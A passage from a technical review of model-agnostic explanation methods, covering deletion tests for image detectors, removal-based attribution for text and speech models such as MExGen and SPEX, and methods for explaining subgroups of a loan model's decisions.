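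Comparing two methods on the same detection avoids the problem, because both curves start from the same response. In such a comparison, D-RISE scored 0.112 and EigenCAM 0.350. Comparing different objects is riskier. D-CLOSE had a deletion score of 1.2% for small objects and 12.6% for large ones, but this doesn't show that its maps are more faithful for small objects, because hiding a small part of a photograph can remove a small object completely.

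### One method on four classifiers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used RISE as a common reference for two convolutional classifiers (ResNet18 and DenseNet121) and two transformer classifiers (Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny). They also chose a suitable model-specific method for each classifier. They used Grad-CAM for all except ViT-Tiny, where they used a method that combines attention weights across layers.

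The first task was to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, and the second was to tell defective products and materials from good ones in photographs. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Classifier | Wafers, model-specific | Wafers, RISE | Products, model-specific | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
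| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On the wafers, RISE did better than every model-specific method and scored similarly on all four classifiers, so the large differences in the first column come mainly from the explanation methods, not the classifiers. An auditor who compared only the model-specific maps might have concluded that ViT-Tiny was much easier to explain than the other classifiers.

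On the product photographs, RISE did worse than the model-specific method for three of the four classifiers. Finer grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells didn't solve the problem in a smaller test with 50 images. The grid may still be a cause, since a finer grid needs more masks and Jia and colleagues didn't vary the number of masks.

How pixels are hidden may also matter. Setting a pixel to zero makes sense on a wafer map, where zero already means background. In a photograph of a product, a blank patch could itself look like a defect. Hiding the real defect would then leave the "defective" score high, which would spoil both the RISE map and the deletion test. Jia and colleagues did not try other replacement values on these photographs.

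On the wafers, they did replace the deleted pixels with a blurred copy when they tested the model-specific maps. ViT-Tiny's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, which moved it from first place to third, and ResNet18 came first with 0.559. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the replacement rule used.

### Why a map on the object is not proof

The pointing game scores a map by whether its brightest point falls on the object. For a detector, a map can easily pass this test without explaining anything. A program that put a bright spot in the middle of every predicted box would score well whenever the boxes were roughly right. It would also draw the same map for any two detectors that returned the same box, even if one relied on the object and the other on its surroundings.

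The pointing game can also count a faithful map as a miss. In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car by the road it is driving on. A faithful map would highlight the road, which is outside the car and so counts as a miss. A map that correctly attributed a false hydrant detection to a planted dot would also count as a miss.

On the product photographs, the two kinds of score disagreed for ViT-Tiny. Its attention map overlapped the real defects better than any other map in the comparison, with an overlap of 0.244 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but its deletion score of 0.770 was the worst of the four model-specific methods. The map's position on the defects doesn't prove that it was faithful, and blank patches may have distorted the deletion test, so its faithfulness remains uncertain.

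It helps to test what the map implies about particular regions. If the map for a sink is brightest at the tap, the analyst can cover the tap, run the detector again and see whether it still finds the sink. Covering another area of the same size near the sink shows how much of the effect comes from adding a patch rather than from hiding the tap. Repeating both tests with a blurred or painted patch shows whether the result depends on the type of patch.

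## Explaining text and speech models by removing parts of the input

A text has no fixed list of features, and a language model usually outputs text instead of a score. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as one part of the input, how to remove a part, and how to turn the output into a number.

### What to remove and what to measure

The parts can be tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes), whole words, sentences or documents. Smaller parts give a more detailed explanation but need more queries. Removing sentences or documents is usually enough to find which source an answer depends on. The analyst can keep the question fixed and explain only the effect of the sources.

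Deleting part of a text is simple, but what remains may be ungrammatical or mean something else. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad". A placeholder marks where the deleted text was, but only some models were trained with such placeholders. Another language model can generate a fluent replacement, but this may restore the meaning the analyst wanted to remove.

If the interface gives access to probabilities, the analyst can keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it is after each change to the input. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average over the answer's ℓ tokens:

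score = (1/ℓ)·Σ log p(yₜ, given the altered input and the tokens before yₜ)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the original answer. The interface has to return probabilities for these tokens even when the model would now generate a different answer.

Many interfaces return only text. The analyst then has to collect a new answer to each altered input and compare it with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several measures that work this way:

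- The similarity of the answers' meaning vectors, which Liu and colleagues also used.
- BERTScore, which matches the words of one answer to words with similar meanings in the other.
- BARTScore, the probability that a second language model assigns to the original answer after reading the new one.
- The odds that the original answer implies the new one, according to a model trained to judge this.

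These measures are sensitive to different changes. If "The bridge opened in 1932" becomes "The bridge opened in 1923", the meaning vectors may stay close even though the answers contradict each other. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the analyst should repeat the unaltered prompt to see how much the score varies when the input stays the same.

In tests on news summaries, BERTScore's explanations came closest to those based on probabilities among the text-only measures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues still recommend using probabilities where they are available, because those explanations did well whichever measure the test used. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought that the BERTScore version explained the model better, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

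### MExGen: from sentences to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their method MExGen. It saves queries by scoring whole sentences first, splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scoring again. Each round can use one of three procedures:

- **Leave-one-out** removes one part at a time and records the drop in the score.
- **C-LIME** fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but limits the number of altered copies to a multiple of the number of parts, for example ten. It changes only a few parts in each copy.
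- **L-SHAP** approximates Shapley values by removing a part together with different groups of its neighbours. More distant parts stay in place.

Suppose an article has 30 sentences of 20 words each. With ten copies per part, C-LIME needs 6,000 queries to score all 600 words, but only 300 to score the sentences. If the analyst then splits the top sentence into words, the second round has 49 parts (20 words and the other 29 sentences) and takes 490 queries, for a total of 790.

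Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked the scores with a version of the deletion test that altered up to 20% of the tokens. The table gives the area under the curve of the change in the output, so higher is better here. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text, had at least as many queries as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
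| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News highlights, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News highlights, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME came first or tied for first in four of the five rows. Although leave-one-out needs the least computation of the three procedures, it was close behind on DistilBart and on the questions. It did worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2.

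### When two sentences contain the same fact

Leave-one-out can fail completely when the input repeats information. Suppose we ask a language model when a bridge opened and give it three sentences. Sentences A and B both give the year, 1932, in different words, and C describes the opening ceremony. The model answers "1932". The table gives invented probabilities of that answer for every subset of the three sentences.

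| Sentences kept | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A | 0.85 |
| B | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the probability, because the other still contains the year. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 0.05, which ranks the ceremony first. The Shapley values are 0.375 each for A and B, and 0.05 for C. Removing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.75, which measures how much the answer depends on having the year in the sources. The eight probabilities don't show which of the two sentences the model used.

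The shortcuts in MExGen can cause the same error in a long text. L-SHAP varies only the sentences near A, so if B is farther away, it stays in every copy and A scores 0. C-LIME rarely removes both sentences at once. If it changes two of 30 sentences at a time, only one of the 435 possible pairs is A and B. MExGen might then never split either sentence into words.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends leave-one-out to separate information in the sources from information in the model's memory. It divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores to get a sentence's share. With k sentences, it treats a sentence as a source of the answer if its share is at least 1/k, and otherwise assumes that the content came mostly from the model's memory. In our example, C has the whole total, so this rule would treat C, the sentence about the ceremony,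 as a source and attribute the contents of A and B to memory.

Repeated facts are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that for about a fifth of questions about long documents, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place that annotators had marked. They then tested four models on questions whose input contained such a copy. Between 76% and 94% of the correct answers stayed correct when they hid only the marked place, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every known copy. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test, but the gap was large for all four.

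Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random removals. It scored the marked passage about a third as high as passages without a copy, because it split the credit among the copies. An analyst can avoid this problem by finding the copies and removing them together. An automatic search for copies closed 78% of the gap between the effect of hiding one copy and that of hiding all of them.

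The model can also have the same information in its memory, which no change to the prompt removes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested if removing a source shows whether it supplied a claim. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. ContextCite scored 0.507 on one of them, despite using 64 random removals per claim.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: groups of words that matter together

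In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although only the combination is positive. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such groups directly. A hundred words form about 79 million groups of up to five, so SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few groups matter. It writes the output as a sum with a coefficient F(G) for every group G:

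f = Σ F(G)·(−1)^(number of parts of G that the analyst keeps)

The loan formula is also a sum of this kind, because its features equal +1 or −1. Only three of its eight possible coefficients are not zero: 0.5 for the empty group, 0.1 for savings, and 0.3 for the term and applicant type together. SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. Query the model with sets of masks designed so that the answers reveal sums of coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
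2. Repeat the queries with certain parts switched between kept and removed. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of these parts. In the loan model, reversing the term in every query flips the sign of the 0.3 but not of the 0.1.
3. Work out from the pattern of sign changes which parts form the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
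4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the remaining sums again.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per input, using R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts. In the bridge example, separate scores for the three sentences explain 67% of the variation over the eight sets, and adding a score for the pair A and B raises this to 100%. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score each part separately. For one question with 128 source sentences, SPEX's most important group of three matched the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary.

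GPT-4o mini made a mistake on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction of these two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

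SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) produced equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. On average, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one part from an important group were also important. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks, fits trees to the model's outputs and converts the trees into the coefficients F(G). It may do poorly when a group matters but none of the smaller groups within it do.

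Butler and colleagues tried budgets of 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) queries for an input with n parts, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 sentences and 9,200 to 36,900 for a review of 512 words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model of the separate parts. But the random masks remove about half of the input, so a high R² mainly shows that an explanation predicts the model's answers for badly damaged texts. The explanation could still be wrong about the effect of removing one or two words.

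A successor, ProxySHAP, calculates the interactions in the fitted trees exactly and much faster. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including text. ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' errors, as Regression MSR does. The correction helps with interactions between pairs of parts when the input has fewer than about 30 parts. For long texts or larger groups, it can add more noise than it removes unless the analyst runs a great many queries.

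### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers often test explanations of text models with two scores. Sufficiency measures how much the output changes when only the highest-scored parts of the input remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when those parts are removed. In the bridge example, keeping only A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, so A is nearly sufficient. Removing A changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0. A and B together are just as sufficient as A alone, but their comprehensiveness is 0.75.

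*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied both scores to SHAP explanations of LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal texts. The model predicted which human-rights violations applicants had alleged. The researchers compared ordinary training with training that included a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. They trained each version five times and explained 200 test cases. The table shows how much the predicted probability changed when they kept only the top tokens, so lower is better.

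| Tokens kept | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty worsened sufficiency in all five runs, while comprehensiveness, accuracy and fairness hardly changed. Whether the explanations became less faithful is less clear. SHAP used only 128 altered copies for inputs of up to 512 tokens, too few for a regression to determine a separate score for each token. That may be why keeping ten times as many tokens barely helped in the ordinary model. A model-specific method that needs no altered copies also scored worse after the penalty, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models. But the test replaces at least 90% of the text with placeholders, and the penalty may have changed how the model reacts to nearly empty documents.

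For generated text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, 2026) prompt the model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others, then check whether each new response implies the original sentence. This requires access only to the model's text. Their scores measure how much of the original is preserved, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. El Kacemi and colleagues define the scores the opposite way, so readers need to check the definition before comparing published figures.

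### The model's own account of its reasons

An analyst can also ask a language model which parts of the prompt mattered. Kang and colleagues point out that the reply can have the same faults as any other model output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore treats MExGen scores and model-written reasons as separate kinds of explanation and compares them.

Rezaee and colleagues asked several models to rate how important each prompt sentence was to GPT-4o mini's responses. When GPT-4o mini rated its own responses, the sentence it rated highest was also among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-rated sentences 85% of the time. Gemini had no access to GPT-4o mini's internal workings, so both models may have judged the text as any reader would.

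Removal scores, like all model-agnostic explanations, measure only how inputs affect outputs. They can contradict a model's written explanation of its answer, but can rarely confirm all of it. Suppose sentences A and B both give the year, and the model's explanation cites sentence A as the source. Removing both sentences can show that the answer depended on the year being in the input, but not that the year came from A.

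### Speech

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, explain models that classify recordings. They match each word to its audio segment and measure how that segment affects the prediction, so people can read the results as scores on a transcript. They also edit features such as background noise or prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) to see whether the prediction changes. They tested the method on two models and two tasks, in English and Italian, and describe their results as preliminary.

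The two kinds of edit complement each other. Removing a segment takes away both the word and the way the speaker said it, so it can't show which mattered. Raising the pitch of the whole recording leaves the words in place, so if a model that recognizes spoken commands then changes its answer, it is responding to something other than the words.

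## Explaining a subgroup

A regulator may ask how the loan model treats private applicants, and neither one applicant's scores nor an average over all applicants answers that. If the group is already known, as it is here, the analyst summarizes the instance explanations within it. If nobody knows which groups matter, the analyst can group cases with similar explanations, which suits a first look at an unfamiliar model. For a more specific question, such as where a longer loan term stops helping or where the model makes most of its mistakes, the analyst can group cases by how the model behaves on them.

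### When the group is already known

Averaging the members' attributions can hide a feature's effect, even in the right group, because positive and negative values cancel. With all applicants as reference data, the term's Shapley value in the loan model is 0.15·T·B. For private applicants, this is −0.15 for a long loan and +0.15 for a short one, so the average is zero. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. For private applicants, it gives 0.15 for the term, 0.15 for the applicant type and 0.10 for savings, exactly the same as for businesses.

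The regulator needs to know the effect of a change. For every private applicant, switching from a short loan to a long one has an effect of −0.6. Businesses have the opposite effect, so the two cancel in an average over all applicants. Large individual effects with an average near zero are the usual sign of cancelling, so the analyst should report the spread along with the average.

The scores also depend on the reference data. If the analyst draws replacement values only from private applicants, the term's Shapley value doubles in size to 0.3 and the applicant type's drops to zero, because nobody in the reference data differs in type. The first set of scores compares a private applicant with the average applicant, while the second compares the same applicant with the average private applicant.

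### Clustering explanations

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool built with a retail finance company. The tool compresses each case's list of attributions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists differ most. It then groups the cases with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of k centres. The analyst sees the clusters on a map and can merge or split them.

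In one trial, an expert examined a neural network that scored 6,600 credit applicants on 37 features. He first removed a cluster of applicants for whom no feature had a large attribution. This made the picture tidier, but it discarded the people whose predictions the attributions explained worst. He then described five patterns in the rest. One was based on recent credit inquiries and missed payments, and another on the age of the applicant's accounts. Chan and colleagues also interviewed five data scientists, but the interviews are evidence only of usefulness. The data scientists came up with new hypotheses about the model but distrusted the positions on the map.

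Cases with similar attributions can respond to a change in opposite ways. K-means with two clusters, run on the loan model's Shapley values, puts businesses with long loans in the same cluster as private applicants with short loans, because the term and the applicant type each get 0.15 for all of them. This cluster consists of exactly the approved applicants. A long term helps the businesses, which make up half of the cluster, but hurts the private applicants.

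Clusters also depend on the type of model. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) simulated 1,500 cases in which two routes led to the same class, either a positive first feature with a negative second one or the reverse. The raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values of a decision tree, a set of boosted trees and a neural network all separated the two routes.

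On data from an Alzheimer's study, the single tree produced roughly one cluster for each of its final branches. The boosted trees produced several subgroups within each diagnosis, while the neural network showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease. The network used only patients with complete records, which may explain part of the difference. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that patients in two of the boosted trees' clusters might benefit from different treatments. A trial would need to test this, because the clusters describe how the model reached its diagnoses, not how patients respond to treatment.

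### MAME: a tree of explanations

Clustering finished explanations has another weakness: nothing checks that a cluster's average explanation still matches the model. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, therefore fit the explanations and form the groups at the same time. Their method, MAME, gives every case i its own local surrogate with coefficients θᵢ and minimizes

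Σᵢ { Σ ψ(xᵢ, z)·[f(z) − g(z)·θᵢ]² + αᵢ·‖θᵢ‖₁ } + β·Σ wᵢⱼ·‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

The inner sum runs over altered copies z of case i, and the last sum runs over pairs of cases. The three terms do different jobs:

- The first makes each surrogate match the model f near its own case. ψ gives closer copies more weight, and g can transform the features if a straight line would fit badly.
- The second adds up the absolute coefficients, which pushes small ones to zero and keeps the explanation short.
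- The third penalizes the distance between the surrogates of two linked cases. wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link, and β sets how much agreement counts.

At β = 0 the cases don't affect each other, and MAME produces one LIME-style explanation per case. It then raises β in small steps and merges cases into a group when their surrogates become practically equal. The groups grow until a single explanation covers the whole dataset, so the merges form a tree with instance explanations at the bottom and a global one at the top. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the surrogates of linked cases never move apart as β rises. Once the tree is complete, MAME refits each group's explanation without the third term.

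An expert can use the links to specify which cases should have similar explanations. Without an expert, Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the cases by the model's prediction and linked neighbours in the list. This default is risky because neighbours can have similar predictions for different reasons. In the loan model, it would link a business with a long loan to a private applicant with a short one if both have savings and score 0.9, even though loan length affects them in opposite ways. The first term of the formula works against merging them, but a large enough β outweighs it.

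The researchers tested faithfulness by applying the explanation of the nearest training case to each unseen case and measuring how much of the variation in the model's output these explanations predicted. They compared MAME with methods including Two Step, which clusters LIME explanations after fitting them, and SP-LIME, which picks a few representative LIME explanations. With neural networks and a small number of groups, MAME did best on all four classification datasets. On a fifth dataset, on car fuel consumption, it did about as well as Two Step.

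They also asked 30 data scientists to each guess a loan model's predictions for ten applicants. With MAME, the mean squared error was about 0.036, or a typical error of 19 percentage points. Participants matched the applicant to the right group in 7 of 10 trials with MAME, compared with fewer than 3 with the other two methods. However, the display also showed each group's average prediction, so participants could have guessed well by matching the applicant to a group and ignoring the feature scores.

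### GIME: learning where each explanation applies

A reader with a new case needs to know which group's explanation to use. Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, learn this together with the explanations. Their method, GIME, fixes the number of explanations K in advance. Apart from penalties that keep the result simple, it minimizes

Σₖ Σᵢ p(k, given xᵢ)·Σ ω(xᵢ, z)·[f(z) − θₖ·z]²

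Here p is the probability that explanation k applies to case i, and ω weights the altered copies z as in LIME. GIME alternates between adjusting the regions with the surrogates fixed and refitting the surrogates with the regions fixed. If a region contains cases that its surrogate predicts badly, the loss rises and the region's border moves. Because p depends only on the case's features, a reader can choose an explanation for a new case without querying the model.

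Gao and colleagues tested the explanations on altered copies of unseen cases, which directly checks their faithfulness. The table gives the typical error in reproducing a regression model's output on three tabular datasets.

| Method | Fuel consumption | Wine quality | Crime rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, representative cases | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| MAME | 0.212 | 0.356 | 0.493 |
| MAPLE, another local method | 0.175 | 0.371 | 0.282 |
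| Cluster the data, then explain | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| GIME | 0.127 | 0.236 | 0.240 |

Clustering the raw data and then fitting one surrogate per cluster is a strong baseline that beat MAME on all three datasets. On film reviews, GIME's explanations gave the same label as a BERT language model 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the best alternative. On newsgroup posts, faithfulness to unseen cases slowly declined once there were more than 15 groups.

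In a very small user study, five people predicted the model's output for five cars with each method. They were right 23 out of 25 times with GIME and 20 out of 25 times with the best alternative.

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (*Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, 2025) use the term "meso-level" for explanations between the instance and the global level. Their algorithm, GROUX, clusters the data into groups with a similar balance of outcomes and fits a logistic regression to each. In an income dataset, education had an importance of 0.47 in the youngest of three groups and 0.02 in the oldest. GROUX learns from the true outcomes, so it replaces a black box rather than explaining an existing one.

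GROUX's tests therefore measure accuracy. Within their own groups, its models had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84, against 0.76 for the best competitor. When GROUX also had to assign new cases to groups, it scored 0.74 with the best settings for each dataset, and a decision tree scored 0.72. Averaged over all settings, GROUX scored lower, at 0.62 against 0.67. It also assigns cases to the nearest cluster centre without giving a rule that describes who belongs to each group. An analyst can list the average age and education of a group's members, but two people with the same age and education may be in different groups.

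### CohEx: explaining a group from its own members

LIME and SHAP query the model on inputs from outside the group, so the model's behaviour elsewhere can leak into the group's explanation. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, recompute the attributions with only the group as reference data. For n cases divided into k groups, CohEx minimizes

(1/n)·Σⱼ Σ ‖ω(Xⱼ, x) − eⱼ‖² + λ·√max[(k − k\*)/n, 0]

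Xⱼ is group j, the inner sum runs over its members x, and ω(Xⱼ, x) is the list of attributions for x with the group as reference data. The group's explanation, eⱼ, is the average of these lists. The first term is small when the members' attributions are close to that average. The second term penalizes having more than the k\* groups the analyst asked for.

The groups and the explanations depend on each other, so CohEx goes back and forth between them:

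1. Pick k random cases as centres and assign every case to the nearest one.
2. Recompute the attributions within each group, then average them.
3. Add or remove centres to make the attributions within each group more alike.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling. Restart several times and keep the best result.

Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with three alternatives on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, using SHAP and four groups. The first, "cluster once", skips CohEx's recomputation. The other two, VINE and REPID, normally group curves that show a feature's effect, but here they grouped SHAP values.

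| Method | Loss (lower is better) | Leakage (lower is better) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| Cluster once | 0.48 | 3.19 | 0.39 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Leakage was measured by randomly changing the model's predictions outside a group and recording how much the group's explanation changed. CohEx had much less leakage, as intended. But neither the loss nor the leakage measures faithfulness, since an explainer that gave every case the same scores would get a perfect zero on both.

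The last column shows how similar the groups were when the researchers reran a method on the same data, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. CohEx's groups changed considerably. When Meng and colleagues used LIME instead of SHAP on the bicycle data, the agreement was below 0.02 for all four methods. Groups that don't reappear on a rerun probably reflect noise in the attributions, so an analyst should rerun the whole procedure before naming the groups.

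Another limitation appears in the loan model, where CohEx with SHAP and the marginal rule would split applicants on savings, although only a split on applicant type separates the opposite effects of the loan term. Treating all applicants as one group gives a loss of 0.055. Splitting on savings lowers it to 0.045, while splitting on applicant type raises it to 0.10, because the term's attributions become +0.3 and −0.3 within each group. If the scores were instead the effect of lengthening the loan, splitting on applicant type would bring the loss to zero. Clustering effects is therefore better than clustering Shapley values for finding groups that respond alike.

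### Splitting where an effect changes

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, search for such groups directly. For a chosen feature, REPID computes a curve for every case that shows how the prediction changes as that feature varies. It then looks for the split that leaves the curves in each part as similar as possible:

1. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape counts.
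2. For every possible split on another feature, add up the squared distances between the curves and the average curve of their part.
3. Make the split with the smallest total, and repeat within each part until no split helps.

In the loan model, each applicant's curve for the loan term has two points, one for a short loan and one for a long loan. After centring, every business has the curve (−0.3, +0.3) and every private applicant has (+0.3, −0.3). The average of all eight curves is (0, 0), so each applicant contributes a squared distance of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

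| Split | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.44 |
| Savings | 1.44 |
| Applicant type | 0 |

Savings raise an applicant's whole curve without changing its shape, so splitting on them doesn't help. Splitting on applicant type groups curves with the same shape, and the effect of a long term becomes +0.6 for businesses and −0.6 for private applicants. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the total distance depends only on interactions with the chosen feature. If it is zero, each group's average curve has exactly the same shape as every member's curve, so the distance that remains after splitting measures how faithful the average curves are.

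VINE clusters the curves first and then looks for a rule to describe each cluster. Herbinger and colleagues tried it on simulated data in which one feature's slope ranged from −8 to +16, depending on two other features. VINE found a sensible division when they asked for two clusters, but when they asked for five, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed different effects. REPID splits the data only by rules, so every group has a readable description.

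REPID can miss an interaction among three features because it evaluates one split at a time. If the term's effect depended on the product of applicant type and savings, splitting on either feature alone would not help, and the search would stop before making any split.

REPID also needs a separate tree for each feature. In the loan model, the tree for the term splits on the applicant type, and the tree for the applicant type splits on the term. GADGET, a successor by Herbinger and colleagues, finds one set of regions for several features. It also works with other effect curves, including accumulated local effects. These add up small changes in the prediction, using only cases whose values are close to the point in question, and so avoid many of the off-distribution inputs that REPID's curves require when features are correlated.

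### Groups with unusual error rates

An analyst who also knows the true outcomes can look for groups in which the model is often wrong. DivExplorer (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, *Looking for Trouble*, 2021) checks every combination of attribute values that covers at least a chosen share of the data. For each combination, it computes the divergence, which is the group's error rate minus the error rate on the whole dataset.

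Suppose the loan model is wrong about 50% of the private applicants who want long loans and 10% of all others.

| Group | Error rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 0 |
| Long loans | 30% | +10 points |
| Private applicants | 30% | +10 points |
| Long loans, private applicants | 50% | +30 points |

DivExplorer uses Shapley values to divide the 30 points between the two attributes. "Long loan" contributes 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 15, and so does "private applicant". Here too the equal shares don't show the interaction, since each attribute alone accounts for only 10 points.

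With so many combinations of attributes, some subgroups will look bad by chance. Ten attributes with three values each form over a million combinations, counting those that use only some of the attributes. If the model were equally accurate for everyone and all the combinations were large enough to test, about 50,000 would still show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level without correction for multiple tests.

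*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) shows how unreliable the results of an uncorrected search can be. The study searched census data for groups in which an income model ranked people poorly. The top five groups from the uncorrected search averaged 27 members, and none passed a significance test on separate data. On average, only about one person in each group had a different outcome from the rest, so ranking that one person badly could make the model seem to fail for the whole group.

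Their full method favours larger groups with a better mix of outcomes and gives a lower score to a group that adds little to a more general one. It compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and mix, using data not used in the search, and corrects for the number of tests. The top five groups now averaged 6,492 people, and 77 of 100 candidates passed. In a dataset of only 690 credit applications, none of the 41 candidates passed.

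Siegl and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the model's scores for a group of 54 people. The full method's top-ranked groups overlapped heavily with this one, while the plain search missed it. With two other measures of performance, the full method missed it too, so a single search can fail to find a weak group that exists.

A change in who applies can also look like a change in the model. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to attribute a change in the average prediction to changes in the size of subgroups. In breast cancer data, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. *SHAPSHIFT* attributes most of this difference to a larger share of cases with few "normal nucleoli", a recorded cell feature.

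### One piece of advice for a whole group

A group counterfactual is a single change that would reverse the decision for many people. The analyst can judge it by the share of members for whom it works and by the average effort it requires. "Save some money first" works for none of the refused applicants. "Ask for a short loan" works for every refused private applicant, with or without savings, but for only half of all refused applicants, because the refused businesses already want short loans.

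Advice is therefore more helpful when each piece is paired with the subgroup it suits. For example, private applicants might be told to ask for a short loan and businesses for a long one. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) proposes a method that learns short lists of such pairs. The explanation should give the advice's success rate for each subgroup separately. If nine-tenths of the refused applicants were private, and asking for a short loan worked for all of them but for no business, the overall success rate would be 90%.

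### Explanations that fit some groups worse

The same imbalance can make an explanation less faithful for a minority. Suppose 90% of applicants are businesses and the analyst fits one linear surrogate to the loan model's scores. The best fit is 0.5 + 0.24·T + 0.1·S, which accounts for 68% of the variation. Its error is 0.06 for every business and 0.54 for every private applicant. It also implies that a long loan helps private applicants, when it hurts them.

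*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on two types of model, using real data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. The explanations matched the model significantly better for some demographic groups than for others. Fitting the explanations with robust machine learning techniques reduced these gaps in some settings but not all.

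In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared explanations across groups on several properties, including faithfulness and stability. Gaps between groups were more likely when the explained model was complex and highly non-linear, and some methods, including SHAP, were more prone to them than others.

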